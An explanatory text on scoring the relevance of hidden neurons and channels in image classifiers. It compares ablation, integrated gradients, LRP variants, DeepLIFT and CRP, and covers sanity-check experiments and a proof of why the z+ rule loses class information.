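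The tests covered 50 random classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, with up to 16 selected channels per target. The contrast between selected and random channels was largest in one of GoogLeNet's last blocks, where removing the selected channels reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing the same number of random channels had little effect. Keeping only the selected channels also preserved much more accuracy than keeping random ones. With four or eight channels per target, the results were less stable, and with 20 or more there was hardly any loss.

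Outperforming random channels is a weak test, however, because many channels contribute little to any given class. *NeurFlow* offers a more demanding test by comparing several scoring methods with each other. Cao and colleagues removed 500 random groups of 1 to 50 channels and measured how much the set of 50 image patches that most activated the target changed. They correlated this change with the sum of the group's absolute scores. For single channels, the correlation for integrated gradients was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in some. It weakened as the groups grew, as one would expect if the channels' effects are not additive.

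On average, integrated gradients did better than LRP, saliency and SmoothGrad, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, which also averages gradients between references and the input. But the effect measured here is a change in what a hidden channel responds to, not in the logit. Using absolute scores also hides whether a channel excites or inhibits its target. The result therefore supports using integrated gradients to trace links between layers, but is weaker evidence about which score best predicts the effect on a class.

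Melander and colleagues test how groups of channels affect the class. Their method, contribution decomposition, uses integrated gradients with ten steps to compute each channel's contribution to the top logit for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time, to find sets of channels that tend to contribute together. Each pattern, or mode, gives every channel a weight. They keep only positive contributions, so the modes describe support for a class.

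For each class, researchers found the mode whose strength best matched the presence of that class, then either removed its highest-weighted channels from ResNet-50 or kept only those channels. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes mostly intact. With only the selected channels kept, the network could recognize little besides black widows.

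They then repeated the procedure with modes learned from activations. With these modes, they had to remove more channels to stop the classifier from recognizing a class, and the removal harmed other classes more. This comparison is fairer than one with random channels, because both sets of modes come from the same procedure. The result confirms, for groups of channels in a large classifier, what the correlation of 0.07 suggested for single filters. It doesn't rank relevance methods, though, because Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients for all the removal experiments.

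The effects were weaker in a vision transformer. Removing a whole attention layer, or a whole block of fully connected neurons, lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connections carry information from earlier layers past the removed part. A small effect there doesn't mean that a score was wrong about what the neurons contributed. Activation was misleading in the deeper half of the transformer, where removing the features most active for a class lowered performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these features may inhibit the class they represent.

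### Testing connections between layers

The results so far count the effect of removed neurons along every path to the output. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) measure how much relevance flows through two or more chosen sets of neurons in different layers. They divide the output's relevance among all paths that visit one neuron per layer. The joint relevance of several sets is the total relevance of the paths that pass through all of them, and the relevances of all paths sum to 1.

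One can compute joint relevance by running an ordinary LRP backward pass and setting the relevance of all other neurons to zero at the chosen layers. For two neurons in adjacent layers, the joint relevance is the message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ that LRP passes from the upper neuron to the lower one, divided by the total relevance.

To check joint relevance, they need an ablation effect that belongs to both sets. For sets $S$ and $T$ in two layers, they define the joint contribution as

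$$C(S, T) = y - y_{\setminus S} - y_{\setminus T} + y_{\setminus S, T}$$

where $y_{\setminus S}$ is the logit after removing $S$. Rearranged, this is the fall from removing $S$, plus the fall from removing $T$, minus the fall from removing both. If the two sets affect the logit separately, the falls add up and the joint contribution is zero. If all of $S$'s influence passes through $T$, then removing $S$ as well as $T$ makes no further difference, and the joint contribution equals the whole effect of $S$.

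For example, removing B from the toy network lowers $y$ by 1, removing $h_1$ lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. The joint contribution of B and $h_1$ is therefore 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The table lists all six pairs, with relevances computed by LRP-0 in units of the logit.

| Pair | Joint contribution | Joint relevance | Two LRP scores added up | Fall when both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
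| A and h1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B and h1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C and h1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and h2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B and h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C and h2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns are bad at this task. A has no connection to $h_2$, but their LRP scores add up to 3 because A is important elsewhere. The drop from removing both neurons includes everything that flows through either one.

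Xiong and colleagues use these two columns as rivals, along with the sum of activations. They tested all four measures on a small fully connected network for handwritten digits and on VGG-16. These are the correlations with the joint contribution:

| | Digits, two hidden layers | Digits, pixels and two hidden layers | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
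| LRP scores added up | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion of all sets | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Activations added up | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.162 |

The low figures in the third column show that adding up two channels' separate scores can't reveal whether the channels work together. Nobody designed LRP or occlusion scores to be added up for that purpose. The figures don't show that LRP scores for channels in VGG-16 are worthless, since joint relevance is itself calculated with LRP, and they don't measure how well LRP predicts the effect of removing one channel.

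Joint relevance captures much of the interaction between layers, especially in the small network. Its lead is much smaller for clusters (groups of positions with similar activations) taken from an early and a late part of VGG-16. Like LRP, it also fails to account for silent neurons. If we treat B and C as one set, their joint contribution with $h_2$ is 2, but their joint relevance is 0.

### Ablation as its own judge

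When researchers compare scores with the effects of single ablations, the ablation score would correlate perfectly by definition. The comparison can therefore show how well a method that needs less compute approximates ablation, but not that ablation is the right measure of importance. The correlation of 0.92 in GoogLeNet is useful to someone who wants to estimate thousands of ablation effects from one backward pass, but it doesn't count against a method designed to measure something else.

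Removing B from the toy network lowers the logit by 1, but B's Shapley value is 11/6, partly because B helps C to keep $h_2$ off. A test that removes one neuron at a time counts this extra credit for redundancy as an error. Removing both B and C shows that the credit is justified. The logit then falls by 1, whereas the single ablation scores predict that it will rise by 1.

Ablation scores can therefore also fail a test that removes neurons jointly, but such a test is still partly circular. Occlusion did badly in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, even though their standard of comparison consists entirely of occlusion runs. A method that ran the same ablations and combined them with the same formula would match that standard perfectly. All tests of this kind are also subject to the doubts about unnatural combinations of activations, which grow as more neurons are removed and are greatest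 when only a few channels of a layer remain.

The best practical test resembles the intended use. Someone who wants to switch off a single channel can ablate the leading candidates and measure the effect. Anyone planning to remove half of the filters should compare methods by removing that many, using the same replacement value as the finished network, which is zero in pruning.

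## Whether the scores depend on the class and on the trained weights

Someone who prunes a network wants one ranking of its filters for all classes, but explaining why the network labelled a photo "cat" and not "dog" requires scores that can differ between the two classes. The scores should also depend on the trained weights. If randomizing the weights above a neuron doesn't change its score, the score can't reflect how the network uses that neuron.

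Both requirements allow some scores to stay the same when the class or the weights change. Suppose again that the toy network has a rival class with the logit A − 2.5. A adds 3 to both logits, so it should get the same score for both. C should get different scores, because it lowers the target logit and has no connection to the rival. LRP-0 gives C a score of −2 for the target and 0 for the rival, while the z⁺ rule gives it 0 for both.

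### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the second requirement, that the scores depend on the trained weights. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. They used Inception-v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing.

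The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, did not. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of this result to a bug that had kept the heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their test, the guided backpropagation heatmaps still did not depend on the last layer.

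With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photo remained visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception-v3 were randomized. The outline survives because the image is one of the two factors that each method multiplies. The absolute scores also still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

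The same thing happens with hidden neurons, whose activations don't change when only the layers above them do. Suppose random weights give A, B and C each a gradient of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their absolute scores for gradient × activation are then always 3, 1 and 2, as in the trained network, and only the signs are random. A test on hidden neurons should therefore compare signed scores. It should also randomize only the layers above the neurons, since a neuron with random incoming weights no longer detects the same pattern.

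GradCAM's pass is not clear-cut. On structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that equals 1 for identical images, its heatmaps for Inception-v3 stayed about as close to the originals after randomization as those of guided backpropagation. This may be because GradCAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth. The effect on its channel weights is easier to judge. At the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, they are proportional to the final layer's weights, so randomizing the final layer replaces all of them.

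Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set, and compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. The heatmaps from gradients and GradCAM changed again, while those from gradient × input still showed the shape of the digit. This test can't be applied to individual hidden neurons, because a neuron in one network has no counterpart in a separately trained one. They also observed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some heatmaps, but this comparison too applies only to pixels.

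### Explaining another class

These experiments did not include the z⁺ rule, and they covered DeepLIFT and LRP-ε only in an appendix, on handwritten digits. Sixt and colleagues tested z⁺ and DeepLIFT more thoroughly in 2019, using 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

First they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two was very close to 1 for z⁺ and several related rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one example on VGG-16, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. Randomizing VGG-16's weights from the top down divided the methods into the same two groups, and the z⁺ heatmaps hardly changed even when some convolutional layers were random.

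Their third test is the most informative about hidden neurons. They started the backward pass from two unrelated sets of random relevance scores. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two resulting sets of scores, which is 1 when the sets are proportional. In convolutional layers, they compared the scores of all channels at the same position. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule they tested except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4. In the six-layer network, the median for z⁺ was above 0.999999.

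| Method | Dependence on the class and on the weights above |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Depends on both, because it runs the network itself |
| Gradient | Changed clearly in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues |
| Gradient × activation, LRP-0 | Signs change, but absolute scores partly follow the activations |
| GradCAM | Passed according to Adebayo and colleagues, though not clearly on SSIM |
| DeepLIFT | Passed all three tests by Sixt and colleagues |
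| LRP with z⁺, Deep Taylor Decomposition | Hardly changed |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Cosine similarity still approached 1 |

In experiments on VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) also found that LRP rules differ in how much they depend on the class. The z⁺ rule gave nearly identical rankings for the two most likely classes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with random classes, because the top two are often similar, such as two breeds of dog.

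### Why z⁺ loses track of the class

Under z⁺, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative. One can write the shares for a whole layer as a matrix $Z^+$, with one column for each neuron above. Going down several layers means multiplying these matrices:

$$R^{(l)} = Z_l^+ \, Z_{l+1}^+ \cdots Z_L^+ \, R^{\text{out}}$$

Only $R^{\text{out}}$, the relevance at the output, depends on which class one explains. The matrices are the same for all classes.

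Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other unit in that lower layer. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the opposite class starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
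| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Each layer mixes the two units and cuts the difference between the classes' scores to a third. After five layers, the scores for two opposite classes are nearly identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general to products of non-negative matrices, whose entries are all positive or zero. Multiplying such a matrix by another replaces its columns with sums of the old ones, weighted by non-negative numbers, so the columns can only move closer together. In the limit they are all multiples of one column, so the product has rank one and turns any starting vector into a multiple of that column.

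The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns without overlap. Two columns don't overlap when their neurons send relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons. Fully connected layers meet the overlap condition. In convolutional layers, neurons at distant positions send their relevance to separate places, so mixing across the image is slower. With 1 × 1 filters, relevance never moves between positions, and the scores converge separately at each one. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, seven multiplications were enough to make the columns proportional to within rounding error.

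If we ignore the relevance that biases absorb, conservation fixes the total. Far below the output, a neuron's score is therefore approximately

$$R_j(x, c) \approx y_c(x)\, p_j(x)$$

where $p_j$ is a share that doesn't depend on the class. The class only sets the scale, and rescaling a heatmap for display removes even that. If the logit is negative, every score changes sign, which is why Sixt and colleagues also compared each heatmap with an inverted copy.

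Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose each unit in the example sends 4/3 of its relevance straight down and −1/3 to the other unit. The total is still 1, but each layer now multiplies the difference between the classes by 5/3. After five layers, the first class has scores of about 6.9 and −5.9, and the second class has the reverse. The scores still depend on the class, but any small error at the top grows at the same rate. In the experiments, LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 also depended more on the class in VGG-16 and gave noisier heatmaps.

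DeepLIFT's scores depend on the class for the same reason. Its multipliers for a weighted sum are the weights, so positive relevance can become negative and vice versa. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by changing DeepLIFT so that the positive and negative parts no longer mixed, and it then converged as z⁺ does.

The rank-one argument doesn't cover every method that fails. For example, it doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by matrices with negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a broader theory, in which the scores are insensitive because they become increasingly aligned with the input from layer to layer. This theory needs milder assumptions and also covers guided backpropagation, but its conclusion for z⁺ is similar.

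### Near the output and far below it

The first backward step from the logit depends on the class, because z⁺ gives neuron $j$ in the layer just below a share of the relevance proportional to $a_j w_{jc}^+$, where $w_{jc}$ is the neuron's weight for class $c$. In ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer lie above the last convolutional layer, so z⁺ can rank that layer's channels differently for each class. In VGG-16, relevance passes through three fully connected layers before it reaches the last convolutional layer, and each of them mixes it further. For a channel near the input, the z⁺ score estimates how much the channel contributes to the layers above it, regardless of the class.

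That is a serious fault when explaining one label, but perhaps not when pruning. Yeom and colleagues summed z⁺ scores over images of all classes to find filters that could be removed from the network, so they had little need for scores that distinguish between classes on the same image. This may partly explain why z⁺ did well in their tests.

Using different rules in different layers helps down to the layer where z⁺ starts. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16, the scores that reach the last convolutional layer depend on the class. If z⁺ is used in the layers below, it converges from there on. With this combination, Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the weights mainly made some regions of the heatmaps stronger and others weaker, while the details within each region stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting the brightness of a fixed picture on an 8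 × 8 grid. The class can therefore affect how much relevance a position in an early layer gets, but it hardly affects which channels at that position get it.

Mixed rules did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. The network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Another remedy is contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018. It computes z⁺ scores once for the chosen class and once for all the other classes, scales both sets to the same total and subtracts the second from the first. In the toy network, the scaled scores of A, B and C are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for the target and 1, 0 and 0 for the rival. The differences are −0.25, 0.25 and 0, which correctly show that B favours the target over the rival but still miss C's effect.

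The difference becomes very small in lower layers. After five layers of the two-unit example, it is 0.004 for one unit and −0.004 for the other, and each further layer divides it by three. Sixt and colleagues therefore object that the subtraction doesn't solve the underlying problem. The remaining difference has the right sign in this example, but rescaling makes it look as strong as a large one. A related method introduces negative shares only in the last layer, and the same objection applies to it if there are more fully connected layers below.

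### What random weights leave unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers read too much into these tests. They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the weights, but better in tests that altered the image. For the second kind, they used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photos, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photo with blurred patches and measured how much the output fell.

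One reason for the contradiction is noise. SSIM is lowest for heatmaps that have nothing in common, so a method that returned random numbers each time would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success.

Binder and colleagues also show that a network keeps some of its original behaviour when its upper layers are randomized. When they randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values, because the skip connection carried the original signal past the random layer. A correct explanation should therefore also stay similar to the original one.

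Even without skip connections, strongly active neurons tend to keep contributing more than weakly active ones. Suppose that every neuron in a group $L$ is at least $K$ times as active as any neuron in a group $S$, and that both feed one neuron through random weights with a mean of zero. If $L$'s total contribution is positive, the probability that $S$ contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

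For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. If $S$ has 100 times as many neurons as $L$, it rises to 25%. The result is about neurons just below the random layers, so it applies directly to hidden-neuron scores. It is also a second reason to compare signed scores. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect the scores at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

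This is a good argument against using SSIM to rank methods, but it doesn't refute the evidence against z⁺. The comparison between two classes doesn't randomize any weights, the cosine test doesn't use SSIM, and the proof about non-negative matrices doesn't depend on any heatmap. The LRP heatmaps that Binder and colleagues use to illustrate their argument also came from a mixture of rules, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers.

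The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these pictures, because they highlighted the right object and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failure on such tests as the typical fault of methods that modify the backward pass, with guided backpropagation as its example.

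### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a task where the relevant part of the image is known. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects, and a total of about 140,000 questions, such as what colour a certain object is. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They measured how much of each heatmap's relevance fell on the objects the question was about.

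LRP did best with the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer and the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer. Mixed rules did as well or slightly worse, and LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by their results on the benchmark itself, so the comparison shows each method at its best.

The success of z⁺ is consistent with the rank-one argument because the question is an input to this network. The network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of positions in the last convolutional layer, and neurons in later layers respond more strongly where the question matches the object. Changing the question therefore changes the activations, which z⁺ uses to divide relevance.

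This explains why the z⁺ heatmaps depended on the question but not on the answer when Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with 1,000 heatmaps from a network with 93.47% accuracy. If someone retrained the last layers to call spheres cubes, the heatmaps would not reveal it. An ordinary image classifier has no question to guide its activations, so the good results on this benchmark don't show that z⁺ can tell classes apart in such a classifier.

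Arras and colleagues reply that heatmaps for different classes should look similar in an ordinary classifier, because the network detects all important features and only its final layer combines them into class scores. This is partly true, since the activations are the same for every class, but their effects differ between classes. For example, Zhou and colleagues' waterfall unit mattered far more to "waterfall" than to most other classes. A relevance score should be able to reflect such differences.

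Knowing the right answer to a task also doesn't guarantee knowing how the network found it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand, so that it detects certain colours, counts their pixels and picks the most common colour. They then know which pixels affect the output, and in which direction.

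A method passed if its F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted, reached 0.5. DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT that averages over references, passed when signs were ignored but failed when positive or negative pixels were tested separately. Integrated gradients passed with the true background colour as its reference, a dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel, but failed with black. Occlusion was similarly sensitive to the replacement colour. GradCAM passed for pixels that support the class, the only kind it is meant to find, although enlarging its coarse grid to the size of the image made it less precise.

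These results are about pixels, and the problem with signs may not extend to all hidden neurons. Above the colour detector, the network has one channel per colour and only adds up its activations, so the direction of a neuron's effect there is obvious. The reference still matters for hidden neurons, because DeepLIFT and ablation need one for them too.

*AttributionLab* also casts doubt on the image-altering tests that Binder and colleagues compared with the randomization tests. Zhang and colleagues gave their network extra channels that react unpredictably to colours it was not built for, much as a trained network may react to unfamiliar images. They then ranked the explanation methods by three common pixel-altering tests and correlated each ranking with the one based on the known answer.

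| Test | Without unpredictable reactions | With unpredictable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion of pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion of pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removal of random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Binder and colleagues used blurred patches, which resemble a network's training images more than arbitrary colours do, so their results may be more reliable than the worst of these figures. Ablating hidden neurons can cause the same problem by creating unnatural activations.

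## Explaining one prediction with neuron scores

Even a trustworthy relevance score, such as 0.8 for channel 274, can't explain a prediction unless people also know what the channel detects and where in the photo it detected it. A heatmap that highlights a bird's eye shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network used the eye's colour, its shape or both.

### One heatmap for each channel

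Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives each important channel a score, a heatmap and a set of example images. For one photo and one class, it works as follows:

1. Run LRP from the class logit down to a chosen hidden layer and add up the relevance in each channel.
2. Pick the channels with the highest totals.
3. For each of these channels, set the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero and continue LRP down to the pixels.
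4. Find the images in a dataset on which the channel is most relevant, and show the parts that matter to it.

The third step adds a switch to the usual formula:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\, s_k R_k$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Ordinary LRP selects one class at the output in the same way. CRP can also select channels in several layers, so that only relevance passing through a selected channel in each of those layers reaches the pixels. Computing each heatmap takes about as long as a backward pass.

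LRP conserves relevance, so the pixel values in a channel's heatmap add up to the channel's score, apart from what the biases absorb. Comparing these scores can correct the impression an ordinary heatmap gives. In one photo of a dog, the ordinary heatmap drew attention to the eye, but the "fur" channel had a higher score than the "eye" channel. The eye's relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, which made them bright, while the fur's was spread over much of the dog.

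The heatmaps may separate channels less well if the layers below the chosen one use the z⁺ rule. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues found should apply, so if two channels are relevant at the same position, the rule will distribute their relevance in increasingly similar proportions as it moves down the layers. Their heatmaps can highlight different parts of the photo, but will hardly differ in the details within one part. The reader then needs the example images to see how the channels differ.

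### Choosing examples by relevance

To find out what a channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images on which it is most relevant to a class, rather than the images that activate it most, as is usual. They call this relevance maximisation. One can rank the images by the channel's total relevance or by the highest relevance of any single neuron in it.

The two kinds of collection differ because a strong activation may have no effect in later layers. Suppose that channels P and Q feed a neuron that computes ReLU(P − Q). An image with P = 5 and Q = 6 activates P strongly, but the neuron outputs zero, so P gets no relevance through it. An image with P = 2 and Q = 0 activates P less, but the neuron outputs 2, so P gets relevance through it.

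For one channel of VGG-16, eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation were kinds of cars, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The three classes with the highest relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The channel seems to detect both cars and coarse patterns, and the network uses the coarse patterns mainly to recognize reptiles. The channel ranked second in its layer by relevance on the image where its relevance was highest, an alligator, but 27th on the image where its activation was highest, an ambulance.

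Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both collections because they give different information. Relevance is also biased toward images with large logits, because LRP starts from the logit. If two images divide their relevance in the same proportions but one has twice the logit, the channel gets twice the score on that image. Dividing each score by the logit would remove this effect.

Whole images can still mislead people about what a channel detects. One collection included a photo of a field of flowers, but the channel had responded to red and orange pots near a corner. To avoid this problem, CRP crops each example to the receptive field of the most relevant or most active neuron and can black out pixels whose heatmap values are below 40% of the maximum.

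### What the channels revealed

For a photo of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. Using CRP, Achtibat and colleagues found channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head, but the most relevant channel detected the dots on the bird's body. The red-spot channel was also the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

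In a photo of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark. The images that most activated the relevant channels suggested that the channels respond to white strokes, while the images in which these channels were most relevant showed that the network used them to detect writing. Zeroing the 20 most relevant channels one after another showed that the watermark contributed to the prediction but did not determine it.

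The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels. Photos of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel to detect spiderwebs and a puma's whiskers, so removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could make the network worse at recognizing spiderwebs and pumas.

Signed relevance scores can distinguish channels that seem to encode the same concept when judged by their activations. In VGG-16, for example, four channels respond to buttons or keys. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Class contrasting with DeepLIFT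 is also used to find what separates similar classes, but CRP shows the differences for each channel.

These are individual cases, and the researchers named the channels by looking at the examples. To test more systematically whether CRP helps people who aren't experts, they trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw one kind of explanation.

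| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| GradCAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The other two groups saw LRP and SHAP heatmaps. Overall accuracy was significantly higher with CRP than with any of the other four methods. Participants who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, so confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity.

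The result is good evidence that the full CRP explanation helps people check for a known flaw. But only the CRP group saw example images, so the study doesn't show how much the channel heatmaps contributed, or whether examples chosen by activation would have worked as well. The participants also knew which flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unexpected one.

### From a region back to the channels

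CRP starts with a channel and finds the pixels that contribute to its score. One can also start with a region, such as a dog's head, and find the channels that carry its evidence. In the path-based account of Xiong and colleagues, a channel's score is the sum of all the paths through that channel, and CRP also keeps track of the pixel where each path ends. The same paths can therefore be used to find either the pixels for a channel or the channels for a region.

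To see this in the toy network, suppose it has two input pixels, one on a dog's head and one on its body, both with a value of 1. Let A = 2 × head + body, B = body and C = head + body, so the activations are still 3, 1 and 2. The table shows how much of each neuron's relevance goes to each pixel.

| | Head, LRP-0 | Body, LRP-0 | Head, z⁺ | Body, z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
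| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is the CRP heatmap of one neuron, and each column shows which neurons carry the evidence from one region. The column totals form the ordinary heatmap. Both rules produce the same totals, even though only LRP-0 shows that C counted against the class. Two methods can therefore produce identical heatmaps but score the neurons differently.

Gibaru and Nyiri compute a whole column at once. They multiply each neuron's relevance by the share of its own evidence that comes from the region $M$:

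$$R_k^M = R_k\, s_k(M), \qquad s_k(M) = \sum_j q_{jk}\, s_j(M)$$

where $q_{jk}$ is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that the LRP rule sends to neuron $j$. The calculation starts with 1 for every pixel in the region and 0 for every other pixel, then moves up through the network, so one forward pass covers all neurons. For A, the share from the head is 2/3. With a rule such as z⁺, the shares are never negative, so they are true fractions. With signed rules, the numbers still add up correctly but are no longer fractions in the usual sense.

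In November 2026 they applied this to VGG-16 and 200 annotated photographs, 63 of cats and 137 of dogs. These are the median results for z⁺ and for LRPN with α set by each neuron's activity:

| | z⁺ | LRPN |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance per pixel, head divided by body | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Channels that carry half of the head's evidence | 24 of 512 | 31 of 512 |
| Share of the top ten head channels' evidence that comes from the head | 76% | 73% |
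| Channels in the top ten for both head and body | 3 | 2 |

Under z⁺, the head received more relevance per pixel than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. The channel counts are for the last convolutional layer. One layer block earlier, half of the head's evidence was spread over 65 channels, so the evidence becomes concentrated in fewer channels towards the output.

Gibaru and Nyiri reasonably conclude that largely different channels represent the head and the body. The overlap is still far above chance, though, because two random sets of ten channels out of 512 would share only about 0.2 on average. Some channels probably respond to features of the whole animal, such as fur. The sample excludes close-ups and photos where cropping removed part of the head, so the ratio of 2.5 may not hold for pet photos in general.

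The results describe how these rules divide the logit, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that they are not a causal test. Testing whether the network needs the head channels would require ablating them. The high relevance of the head also does not show that the network tells breeds apart by their faces, because z⁺ scores in VGG-16 depend so little on the class.

### One prediction, several rankings

The channels that appear in an explanation depend on the score used to rank them. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "remote control", and five channels connect to the logit through only a linear layer without a bias. The activations and weights are invented, and DeepLIFT uses a black image as its reference.

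| Channel | Activation | On black image | Weight | Gradient × activation | z⁺ | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round buttons | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Keyboard keys | 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Dark shape | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Fingers | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Plain surface | 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If an explanation shows only the two highest scores, gradient × activation gives "round buttons and a dark shape". Ranking by absolute value gives "round buttons, despite some keyboard keys". DeepLIFT gives "round buttons and fingers", because a black image activates the dark-shape channel even more than the photo does. The z⁺ rule gives the same top two as gradient × activation, but even its full list doesn't show that the keys counted against the label.

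Because there is only a linear layer above, neither score for the dark-shape channel has any approximation error, and each is correct for its own reference. An explanation should therefore name the reference and list the strongest channels for and against the class separately.

### Measuring the disagreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_j$ is the difference between channel $j$'s two ranks and there are $n$ channels without ties, it is

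$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Two simpler measures are the number of channels that appear in both top-$k$ lists and the share of channels whose scores have the same sign. The next table compares the signed gradient × activation scores with the alternatives.

| Compared with | Rank correlation | Shared channels in the top 2 | Sign differs for |
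|---|---|---|---|
| Its absolute values | 0.4 | 1 | Keyboard keys |
| z⁺ | 1.0 | 2 | Keyboard keys (z⁺ gives 0) |
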